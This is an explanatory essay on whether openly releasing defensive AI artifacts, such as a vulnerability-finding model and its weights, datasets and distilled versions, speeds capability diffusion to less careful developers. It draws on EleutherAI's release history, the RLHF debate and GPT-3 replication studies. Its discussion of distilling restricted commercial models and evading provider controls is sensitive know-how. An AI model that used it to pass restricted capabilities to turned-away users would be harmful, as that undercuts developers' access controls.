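# Open release of defensive AI tools and the spread of capability to developers behind the frontier

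## Why might a small budget understate a project's effect?

A defensive AI project builds or adapts AI mainly to protect against harm. One project might search software for flaws so that maintainers can fix them before an attacker finds them, while another might screen orders for synthetic DNA. The companies that train the most capable models now spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and defensive projects are often tiny by comparison. A group with a couple of million dollars may therefore seem unable to move the frontier, which is the most capable AI that any developer has at a given time.

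A project with a small budget probably has little effect on the frontier. Its budget is a much less reliable guide to its effect on developers behind the frontier, because the project may publish what it makes, and a copy costs almost nothing.

### From base model to release

A hypothetical team of six has $2 million and one year, and wants a model that finds security flaws in source code.

A language model is mostly a huge list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Nobody programs in rules for finding flaws. Everything the model can do is in the weights, so anyone with the weights file and a computer powerful enough to run it has the model.

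Six people with $2 million can start with an open-weight base model, which another developer has already trained on an enormous amount of text and code and whose weights anyone can download. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of data chosen for the task. Here that might be 40,000 pieces of code, each with a known flaw, its location and the repair. The team may also train the model by trial and error. The model produces an input meant to crash a program, an automatic checker runs the program, and training reinforces the attempts that worked. If the examples include little explanation, the team can have a stronger commercial model write out why each piece of code is unsafe, then train their own model on those answers, a method called distillation.

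All this happens after the base model's initial training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that gains in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply at this stage, although more computing power in the initial training still helps.

At the end of the year the team has several artifacts, meaning things that other people can reuse: the fine-tuned weights, the 40,000 examples, the checker's code, a benchmark for scoring rival tools, and the recipe, which is the data choices, settings and steps needed to repeat the training run. The team can put its artifacts on a public website (an open release) or approve each person who downloads them (a gated release). It can also keep everything, run the model on other people's software itself, and privately send the maintainers a list of the flaws it finds. The choice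 matters because a thief with access to the model can use it to find the same flaws a maintainer would.

### The argument from budget share

People make the case for not worrying more often in passing than in full, so this version is a reconstruction. The argument is that capability follows spending, because laboratories get better models by buying more computing power, data and researchers. Almost any defensive project has a tiny budget share, meaning its spending divided by that of frontier laboratories, so its contribution to AI capability is tiny too, and the team should get on with finding flaws.

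There is good reason to think spending matters, since the companies with the most evidence about what it buys keep spending more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A $2 million project costs 0.01% of what a laboratory spending $20 billion a year spends annually, or about 53 minutes of its spending. Twenty billion is close to OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025, which Jacobs put at $19.18 billion in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. It is too low for 2026, for which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives about $50 billion as OpenAI's commitment for computing power. Against that figure, the project's share falls to 0.004%, or about 21 minutes.

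The choice of denominator is debatable because a laboratory's computing bill also covers the cost of running its models for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of its models. At that rate, the $2 million is 0.017% of a year's spending, or an hour and a half's worth. The share is small under any reasonable choice of denominator, and including the other laboratories makes it smaller.

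The small team's budget equals 21 minutes of OpenAI's spending, but that equals 21 minutes of OpenAI's progress only if the team achieves as much per dollar as OpenAI does on average. If the team were a hundred times as productive, its budget would buy the equivalent of 35 hours of OpenAI's progress, which would still be too little for anyone to notice at the frontier.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion without doing the arithmetic. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discusses the worry that speeding up any AI application might shorten timelines, meaning that AI would transform the world sooner. Some applications, such as a tool for automated negotiation, are peripheral to core AI progress. Such a tool can affect timelines in only two ways. Its success may add to the hype and attract investment,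 which shortens them, or the project may draw talented people away from other AI work, which lengthens them. Forethought expects the net effect on timelines to be very small, so a well-chosen application matters more for its other effects.

Applications with spillovers are an exception. Automating research in one field, for example, may help to automate it in another. For these applications, Forethought would compare the expected benefit of having the application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if advanced AI as a whole came a little later. The benefit may or may not outweigh any harmful effect on timelines.

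A flaw finder is closer to mainstream AI development than a negotiation tool is, because AI developers also want their coding systems to read code, run it and work out why it fails. The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns more generally that whatever holds back alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, tends to hold back capability as well. Still, with $2 million the spillover to the frontier is probably slight, unless the team has found a method that the large laboratories missed.

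### Whose spending belongs in the denominator?

Both lines of reasoning concern when AI in general reaches some level, not who has it. Many developers and users are non-frontier actors, meaning that the best AI available to them is weaker than the frontier. Some are also less careful actors, who apply weaker safeguards than the leading laboratories do. Capability diffusion is the spread of an existing capability to actors who lacked it, and it can happen even when the frontier isn't advancing.

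OpenAI's budget is the wrong comparison for these actors. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers. Over four quarters, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. The flaw-finding team's $2 million is 1.4% of MiniMax's figure, or about five days of that spending, but it would cover ten years for a group with a budget of $200,000 a year.

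Money spent on making a thing also differs from money needed to make it again. Most research spending buys knowledge of what works. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI put about $5 billion into computing for research and development in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out. A competitor who learns from the frontier which ideas work could therefore, they argue, reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Their shares for the other two companies were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. If the small team's $2 million divides in the same way, which is a guess, somebody with its recipe could repeat the successful run for something between $190,000 and $450,000. Somebody who simply downloads the weights skips even that. (Actual replications,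 attempts to reproduce an existing model's performance, have varied in cost and in how close they came.)

Evidence on how much followers save is limited. If they can skip experiments, a larger share of their spending should go to final runs, and Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, but Z.ai's share hardly differs from OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share also depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Excluding that model's family lowers the share to about 12%, though this method probably understates the true figure. With three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive.

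The budget-share argument is also awkward for the people most likely to use it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), the paper the appendices belong to, argues that a fairly small effort can bring particular applications forward. It recommends methods such as curated datasets, better ways of scoring a task, and further work on models that others have already trained. Even a short speed-up could matter, it argues, because what AI can do now changes a lot in a few months, and because a protective capability might then arrive before the threat it answers. If that is right, the flaw-finding team can hardly believe both that its dataset will bring defensive flaw finding forward by months and that releasing it will help nobody else. The team can consistently say that it advances flaw finding and not AI in general, but it still has to consider how flaw finding could be misused.

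### The reply in four premises

*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project*, another forum post (BOTEC is short for "back-of-the-envelope calculation"), tried to estimate how much a typical small AI project affects timelines and risk. A commenter sensibly objected that such broad reasoning would condemn every improvement in computing, and that anyone who thinks a particular project is harmful should show how. This section tries to do that for an open release.

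1. Others can copy the artifact at almost no cost.
2. For some recipients the artifact removes a bottleneck, the missing piece that kept them from the capability.
3. Some of those same recipients would otherwise have had to wait for it.
4. Earlier access by some of the recipients who would have waited does harm.

The release causes harm only if the people who would otherwise have waited for the capability are the same people who use it to do harm. Suppose the release removes a bottleneck only for hospital security staff, while the criminals who download the model already had something as good. Some recipients would have waited and some do harm, but the release has caused no harm. If some recipients do meet both conditions, the damage depends on how many there are, how much time they gain and what they do with that time. The project's budget is not one of these factors. Whether the damage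 exceeds what defenders gain from the same release is a separate question.

A project with a small budget can have a large effect if other developers can easily copy what it releases. If the team's model has 30 billion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is 60 gigabytes, which takes 80 minutes to download over a household connection of 100 megabits per second. The team cannot recall the file after that. But a much larger model needs costly machines to run, so a recipient with little money may get little use from it even if the file is free. The team may also publish the weights of a model that only works well with a checker it has not released. Requiring approval to download the weights makes the first copy harder to get, but only until someone with approval shares the file.

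Whether a release removes a bottleneck for other developers depends heavily on the kind of artifact. Forethought notes that good data for a specific task is hard to come by in some fields, and that a reliable way of scoring attempts lets a system improve by rapid automatic practice. The team's 40,000 examples and its checker provide that data and scoring. But Forethought also points out that the obstacle to using an application is sometimes something other than the AI. A criminal who lacks a way into the target's network, or the skill to turn a flaw into a working attack, gains little from a longer list of flaws. A company that already has a better dataset also gains little. The premise that a given release removes a bottleneck is false if everyone who takes the artifact is in one of these positions.

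An actor's lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and the actor getting it. Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier the actor gets it because of a release than it would have without the release. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A release that only makes openly available what closed models could already do might save a user who depends on downloadable models part of that time, and on this evidence not much more than half a year. It saves no time for someone who can buy access to the closed model, or who would have downloaded an equally good open one the same week.

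Forethought's appendices list several reasons why a project may achieve less acceleration than it hopes. Companies may already be filling the most profitable gaps, they may cut back their own work when a charitable project does it for them, and automation may make the same work trivially cheap a little later. Forethought meant these as doubts about a project's benefits, but they apply equally to its harms. Forethought guesses that the room for acceleration may be a few weeks or months for the most lucrative or fashionable applications, and many months or even years for neglected ones. A team that follows the usual advice to pick something the market neglects would therefore speed up everybody the most, including people it would rather not help.

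Earlier access does no harm if the people who get it are careful, or if maintainers use the same tool first and fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. The capability may also matter less to crime than its builders fear. Epoch AI reported that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults facing cyber incidents after the launch of Claude Fable 5, a strong model from Anthropic. This is some evidence for less concern, but not much, because Anthropic controls access to Fable 5 in a way that nobody can control a downloaded file, the polls covered only a few months, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

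The copying premise mostly does not apply to a closed project, and without copies the other premises matter little, because the project does not change existing bottlenecks or waiting times. But thieves can still steal its weights, and Denain and Wu list other ways in which followers learn from leaders, including publications, rumours, studying how a model behaves, and finding out that something is possible. If the team sells access to its model, customers can distil it; Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A team that guards its weights, sells no access, says little about its methods and reports flaws privately to maintainers avoids most of this. For such a team, the 21 minutes are a reasonable first estimate of what it adds to anyone's AI.

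## How does helping others catch up differ from advancing the frontier?

If the flaw-finding team publishes its artifacts, the release could improve the best AI anyone has, or it could bring a weaker developer closer to the best. People often call both acceleration, because either can give the weaker developer better AI sooner. The two differ in whom else they affect and in how much warning defenders get.

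Let F(t) be the capability of the frontier at time t, on some scale that goes up as AI improves. If actor i's lag is Lᵢ, its own capability is

Cᵢ(t) = F(t − Lᵢ)

Advancing the frontier raises F. Catch-up shortens Lᵢ and leaves F unchanged.

Suppose frontier capability is at 100 today and rises one point a month, and actor i is eight months behind, at 92. Defenders worry about level 110, at which AI can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack without expert help. Release A is a set of weights that cuts i's lag to six months. Release B is a training method that adds two points to the frontier today and leaves i's lag at eight months.

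| | Frontier reaches 110 | Actor i reaches 110 | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | month 10 | month 18 | 8 months |
| Release A (shorter lag) | month 10 | month 16 | 6 months |
| Release B (higher frontier) | month 8 | month 16 | 8 months |

Actor i gets the capability two months early in both cases. With release A, the time defenders have between seeing the capability at a leading laboratory and actor i having it falls from eight months to six. With release B, defenders keep the eight months but have two months less to prepare before the capability exists anywhere. Release B also gives the capability two months early to every other follower with a fixed lag.

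One release can both help others catch up and advance the frontier. If i adopts the method in release B on the day it comes out, i rises from 92 to 94, where the frontier stood six months ago, so its lag falls to six months. The lag later returns to eight months because the frontier also gained two points, and i needs eight months to reach the frontier's new level of 102.

It makes more sense to draw a separate F for each capability that matters than to use a single number for all of them, because the team's model might be the best in the world at finding flaws in one programming language and years behind at everything else. Even a $2 million project might noticeably raise F for a narrow skill that few people work on.

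### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, make a related distinction about the falling cost of training. If x dollars buy h(x) computing operations, and training turns b operations into performance a(b), then a developer who spends x gets performance

p = a(h(x))

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, which also helps the biggest spenders. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That drop let someone with $5 reach the same accuracy and let someone with $1,000 aim for something better.

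In this model, capabilities spread to developers who spend less and less, but the large spenders stay ahead and reach each new capability first. The main exception is when performance nears a ceiling. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve and others could catch up.

The access effect is not quite the same as catch-up. In the "no release" row of the table, actor i reaches 110 in month 18 with its lag unchanged. A falling price can produce that kind of spread, so a release should be credited or blamed only for the months by which it speeds up the spread.

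The distinction applies well to a released recipe that makes training cheaper. Such a recipe both helps others catch up and advances the frontier, since a leading laboratory can use it too, on far more hardware. The distinction is harder to apply to released weights, because in the basic model people can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop that assumption for published weights, which they treat as a separate and irreversible way around the cost of training. Publishing weights cuts the price of one level of performance to almost nothing but leaves the price of higher levels unchanged. A laboratory that already has a stronger model learns little from downloading a weaker one, so releasing the weaker model's weights helps others catch up and does little to advance the frontier.

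Datasets are harder to classify because Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that data is sufficient. But they mention that one actor's control of high-quality data could shift the competition considerably, so rare data, such as the team's 40,000 worked examples, might help a leader as well as a follower.

Pilz and colleagues also explain why the warning time in the table is worth protecting. A large developer that discovers a dangerous capability can use its stronger models to prepare, for example by finding vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This works only until the capability spreads, so they advise developers to be cautious about speeding up its spread. They think attackers in some fields, including biotechnology, may have such an advantage that even much better defensive models would not offset it.

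### The value of a lead

A shorter lag can matter even when no criminal is involved. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) thought that if developers published more of their code, algorithms and scientific insights, AI would plausibly advance faster, but only modestly, and he gave that effect little weight. He was more concerned that openness would bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more teams end up near the front.

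Bostrom imagined a leading team that has built a very advanced system and needs another six months to make it controllable. If its nearest rival is eight months behind and continues at the same pace, the team can do the work and still be two months ahead. If a release has cut the gap to six months, the rival will catch up just as the team finishes. A team that expects this may skip the work. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip it.

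This argument applies only to releases that help developers close behind the leader. Rival laboratories may put a lot of pressure on OpenAI without committing any crime, and a criminal with one graphics card may gain a lot from downloaded weights without adding to that pressure. Claims that a release "narrows the gap" are therefore not much use unless they specify who is catching up.

Bostrom also gave reasons in favour of openness. Outsiders may judge a system's safety more soberly than the people building it, and wide access makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI. Early openness also has a smaller downside, because information published long before dangerous systems arrive would mostly have spread by then anyway. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. A tool that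 finds software flaws is a safety technique for a program's maintainer, but the difficulty with releasing it is that it can also spread other capabilities.

### EleutherAI's case for release

In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not publish its weights. In a 2021 blog post, EleutherAI explained why it thought releasing such a model would be good for safety. The post is one of the clearest arguments for deliberate catch-up.

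One argument for helping others catch up is that some important safety research needs large models. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, requires access to the weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only at scale. In 2021, researchers outside the big companies had no access to the weights of large models. EleutherAI now counts over 200 papers from its research and over 100 million downloads of its models. These figures suggest real demand, but they don't separate safety research from other uses.

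EleutherAI next argued that models of this size could not cause a catastrophe, since GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened. It added that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. The conclusion about GPT-3 has held up, but the evidence at the time was weaker than it seemed, because OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 and EleutherAI was considering a model that anyone could run without supervision.

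EleutherAI then argued that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. OpenAI had estimated a lead of about six months at best, and EleutherAI's post named six other large models from well-funded organisations. The 99% figure is a guess with no calculation behind it. The list of models is better evidence, but it covers only organisations with money. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, report that each of the group's main models was, when it came out, the largest English model of its type that the public could download, apart from one bigger model that performed very badly. Their release therefore did change which models people without much money could use.

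EleutherAI argued that malicious users with few resources hardly matter. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to do more than 99% of the damage, and thought that keeping the technology from bad actors was futile because anyone well funded could build it. The release was supposed to spare researchers with few resources a wait, but it spared malicious users with few resources the same wait, so the argument works only if those users do little harm. In the case of propaganda, Leahy told VentureBeat that someone who wants extremist text would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm. That was plausible for the language models of 2021, but it isn't evidence about software flaws, where the alternative to a good tool may be a skilled hacker whom the criminal can't afford.

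In the last part of the post, on secrecy, EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, saying that society did not deal with faked pictures by banning the software or restricting research on image manipulation. VentureBeat reported the Middlebury Institute's concern that malicious users could exploit the biases of such models to radicalise people. Leahy replied that cheap, convincing text would inevitably spread whether or not EleutherAI released anything, and that academics needed access to study it. Even if he was right that the spread was inevitable, the release made it happen sooner.

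A later exchange shows how the two effects get mixed up. Hobbhahn and Räuker wrote a forum post about whether safety researchers speed up AI by accident. Somebody speaking for EleutherAI commented that the group's models were far behind the frontier, so they contributed very little to the capabilities of AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The reply was that if a researcher who cares about safety can benefit from access, so can one who doesn't. Both points are right. Being far behind the frontier is a good reason to think that a release barely moves F, but the release can still shorten the lags, and EleutherAI was releasing its models to shorten some of them.

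Leahy and Black later founded Conjecture, an alignment company that keeps its research private by default. Leahy denied that this was a reversal, saying that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything and had held back some discoveries. He did not think publishing GPT-J, one of its models, was a mistake, but he allowed that it might have been. When the founders left, EleutherAI wrote that many more groups now wanted to train and release large models, which freed it to do the interpretability and alignment research it had wanted the models for. Part of its current work is on making safeguards for open-weight models survive fine-tuning, a problem the 2021 post had not raised.

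### How catch-up can reach the frontier

The two-effect model treats F as independent of everybody's lag. In practice a release aimed at followers can also move the leaders.

The most direct way for catch-up work to advance the frontier is for a leading laboratory to use what others publish. EleutherAI's 800-gigabyte collection of training text, the Pile, and its software for testing language models came out of an effort to catch up, and Phang and colleagues report that many groups building language models now use both. They also admit that a company with more resources could take an idea from EleutherAI's public discussions and implement it faster than the volunteers could. That advances the frontier only if the laboratory would not soon have had the same thing anyway. A team of ten put the Pile together, so a big company could presumably have made its own version easily. A new training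 idea is harder to judge, because nobody knows how long the company would have taken to think of it.

Competition is a slower route. A leader with a rival close behind may spend more on research and less on caution, which makes F rise faster. But Bostrom points out that openness can also slow progress. Companies invest partly because they expect to profit from exclusive knowledge, so they may invest less if rivals can copy everything. He cites an economic model in which a philanthropist who gives innovations away crowds out so much commercial research that growth slows. On balance, he still thought that one developer's decision to be more open would probably speed progress, especially for theory and better research methods. A follower also has to get fairly close before the leader needs to react, so weights that bring a developer from three years behind to two probably don't change what the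 leader does.

Publicity can have an effect much sooner, because investors react to what they see, regardless of the budget that produced it. One question in an argument about a safety technique that ended up in ChatGPT was how much effect publicity can have.

### The dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human preferences. Usually, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly with RLHF, came out at the end of 2022 and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

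Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended RLHF research. He argued that more ambitious alignment methods use the same ingredients, and that it is hard to study how a basic method fails until somebody has built it. His argument about the harm was similar to the budget-share argument, but it counted people instead of dollars. He expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to speeding up the field to be small because they are a small part of it and aren't trying to speed it up, although the details of a particular case could overturn this.

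In a footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Even this low estimate is a lot for one person. If 10,000 people were doing comparable research, an average share would be 0.01%. Head count, like budget, can be a poor guide to how much someone speeds up progress when they work on the right thing early.

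A critic in the comments thought the estimate was far too low. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that this was like adding $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that people were excited because ChatGPT was a free assistant anyone could talk to, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written dialogues would have had much the same effect.

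Christiano and the critic were closer on the numbers than they had sounded. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano could accept that. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AGI would come one to four weeks later. The critic said 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly towards AGI than most and saw some chance of a much larger effect on the race. These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and most of the disagreement about RLHF's share was about what OpenAI would have released without it. The critic believed RLHF was responsible for at least half of the effect, which by his estimate is at least four to eight weeks, but its share is close to zero if imitating good dialogues would have worked as well.

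There was some evidence on that, but none of it was conclusive. OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and then a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better, while other commenters noted that OpenAI might have changed other things between the two. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he called it economically unviable. He was relying on someone's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and others thought Microsoft had trained it poorly. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers and more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch largely based on the bad ones. This seems the most plausible account. It also explains how a safety method can be worth so much commercially by removing a reason not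 to launch.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that nearly all research has its effect by making things happen sooner, so one has to weigh the benefits that came early against the harms that came early. He thought that holding RLHF back would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly once they found out.

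The estimates in days and weeks all concern when powerful AI arrives. But the critic said that, apart from timing, he worried most about ChatGPT drawing in more companies, and he considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the leading laboratories at the time. RLHF was also public, and by 2022 EleutherAI had set up a laboratory called CarperAI to work on it. A few days may be a fair guess for how far Christiano's work moved the frontier, but it doesn't include the time these other developers saved.

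## What does each kind of released artifact give its recipient?

The flaw-finding team could release only part of its work, such as the benchmark without the weights, or the weights without the 40,000 examples. An artifact helps only recipients who can supply whatever else they need to use it. A dataset is useless to someone without the computing power to train a model, but a finished model can be very useful even to someone who has never trained one.

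| Artifact | Cost it removes | What the recipient must supply | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All the training | Hardware that can hold and run the model | Anyone who can buy or rent that hardware |
| Distilled model | All the training, and much of the cost of running a large model | An ordinary computer, if the model is small enough | The widest group, including people with one graphics card |
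| Dataset | Collecting, writing and checking examples | A base model, computing power, some skill in fine-tuning | Anyone who can fine-tune |
| Recipe | Failed experiments | Data, computing power, skill, usually a base model | Developers who already train models |
| Training code | Weeks or months of engineering | Data, computing power, people who can adapt the code | Developers with enough chips for the job |
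| Benchmark with automatic scoring | Inventing tasks and grading attempts | A base model that sometimes succeeds, computing power for many attempts | Developers who can train by trial and error |

### Weights and distilled models

Weights save their recipient the most, and anyone can get the software to run them for free.

The hardware can still be a serious obstacle. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights according to its model card. At one byte each, the weights alone fill ten graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and running the model takes more memory still. Many people shrink such models by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits but loses some accuracy. Even at four bits a weight, GLM-5.3 needs five of those processors. In early September the card listed 37 quantized versions, three fine-tuned ones and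 410,074 downloads over the previous month. One person can download a file many times, and the weights had been out for only about a week, but these figures suggest that more people were trying to run the model than to retrain it.

Renting hardware makes it easier to use released model weights. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier estimated that in 2022, $240 would rent enough hardware to run BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, for a day and generate 150 million words. The same number of words from OpenAI's paid service cost about $4,000. But using the paid service took almost no skill, while Cottier thought setting up BLOOM would take a very good computer science graduate three months.

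A distilled model is small enough to avoid most of the hardware problem. If the team trained a model with 3 billion weights to imitate its 30-billion-weight flaw finder, the file would shrink from 60 gigabytes to 6, and a good laptop could run it. The small model would probably miss some flaws that the large one finds. It would also reach far more people, and the team would have no way to limit its use to maintainers.

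### How distillation works

Distillation transfers a skill from one model, the teacher, to another, the student. Suppose a team wants a student that explains why a piece of code is unsafe. It collects 40,000 prompts, each a piece of code with a question attached, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It throws out bad answers, for example by testing whether the teacher's proposed repair stops the program from crashing. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining prompts and answers.

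Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Call the prompt x and the teacher's answer y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ. At each position the student receives the prompt and the teacher's answer so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make the following sum as large as possible across all the examples:

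log pθ(y₁ | x) + log pθ(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log pθ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training raises the logarithm of the probability that the student would write the teacher's whole answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens, to which the student gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5. The product of these is 0.03, so the student has a 3% chance of writing the full answer. Training has the strongest effect on the second token, because the student gave it the lowest probability. If the three probabilities rise to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, the chance rises to 30%. The team hopes the student also improves on code outside the training set.

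A developer can train a student model on a teacher's answers without having the teacher's weights. The set of answers can be quite small if the student starts from a strong base model, as it did in s1 and similar cheap replications. A developer with the weights can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher picked.

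A developer can get a teacher model's answers by querying it or by downloading answers that somebody else has collected. Downloading may save very little money. If the 40,000 answers average 2,000 tokens each and the teacher costs $15 per million tokens, generating the whole set costs $1,200.

The difference in control is much bigger. A company that sells access to a teacher can refuse a customer, limit the number of queries or close an account that seems to be used to copy the model, although some companies still distil models covertly. It can do none of this to people who download a published set of the teacher's answers. They need no account, can train as many students as they like, and can keep using the set after the company withdraws the teacher.

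Querying lets the developer choose the questions, so it can find out where its student fails and ask the teacher about those cases. A published set covers only what its makers thought to ask, but they may have spent months choosing the questions and removing wrong answers, and whoever downloads the set benefits from that work.

If the flaw-finding team's teacher is a commercial model that only approved defenders may use for security work, publishing the teacher's 40,000 explanations would give some of the model's skill to people its developer would have turned away.

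### Benchmarks with automatic scoring

A developer can use a benchmark that scores attempts automatically to train a model by trial and error, as well as to measure it. Because the model doesn't learn by imitating another model, it can in principle become better than any existing one.

The base model has to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. If a developer allows 16 attempts per task, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success on a given task, while a model that succeeds once in ten has a chance of about 81%. The same checker can therefore be nearly useless to its recipients one year and valuable the next because somebody else has released a better base model.

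Keeping some of a benchmark's tasks private protects its value as a measurement, since nobody can train on those tasks. Recipients can still train on the public tasks.

### How a model like GPT-3 spread

The value of recipes, training code and large collections of text is harder to judge, because recipients still have to train a model. The best evidence is a few years old. In 2022, Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar language models, using public sources and exchanges with about 30 experts, to find out who obtained such a model and what delayed everyone else.

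OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. By Cottier's account, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but outsiders had to wait 23 months for the weights of a model he counted as a replication of GPT-3. That model was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022. To count, a model had to have the same design, be trained from scratch, and perform within 2% of the original. OPT only just passed, with accuracy about 2% worse on average across 14 benchmarks, and Cottier later accepted that it was very likely much worse than GPT-3 overall. By a stricter standard, the wait was longer. OPT was also a gated release, although Cottier thought hundreds or thousands of researchers could get approval.

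| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier's figures for GPT-3 are rough, and his 90% range for its final run is $5 million to $33 million. Much of the sevenfold fall would have happened without open publication, because Meta used a newer chip that could be up to six times as efficient. Cottier thought published insights and free software had also made the job easier.

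Computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by expertise. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, all publicly known GPT-3-like models came from machine-learning companies with more than $10 million, or from collaborations that included one. EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 ended with GPT-NeoX-20B, which used about a sixth of GPT-3's training computation and performed significantly worse. Sid Black, its lead contributor, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the group had the necessary talent and lacked only the hardware. Cottier suspected that this was too optimistic, because the group never got far enough to face the problems of a full-sized training run.

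A larger computing budget could partly replace expertise. Cottier estimated that with $10 million for computing, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could replicate GPT-3, because the budget would cover a few failed attempts. With $2 million, replication would have required talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

The other artifacts saved much less. EleutherAI copied many of its training settings from the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier thought saved about a month. He estimated that publishing all the settings generally saves 8% of the computing cost of a replication. The lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, and the lack of a large enough dataset by about four weeks. With both from the start, the group might have finished three months earlier and still lacked enough processors to match GPT-3.

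The lack of training code delayed Meta by only about two weeks, presumably because it had more engineers who could write their own. Released code therefore sped up the weaker developer more. Google and DeepMind gained little from released code or data, since they already had the engineers, the text and the chips. According to Cottier, they hadn't realized how well simply making language models much bigger would work. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, nobody else would have discovered this for another six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. A paper released without code or weights can therefore help leading developers more than free software does.

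### The diffusion cascade

A model as large as GPT-3 does not fit on one chip, so its developers have to split it across hundreds or thousands of chips and keep them all busy. Knowing how to do this was a large part of the expertise that Cottier found scarce. In 2019 NVIDIA, which makes the chips, published code for it called Megatron-LM. A graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, remarked that with the Megatron code and enough money a high school student could do it. Black found Megatron-LM and a similar Microsoft tool frustrating to extend but was glad to have them. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B, BLOOM and the closed commercial model Jurassic-1-Jumbo all used Megatron-LM.

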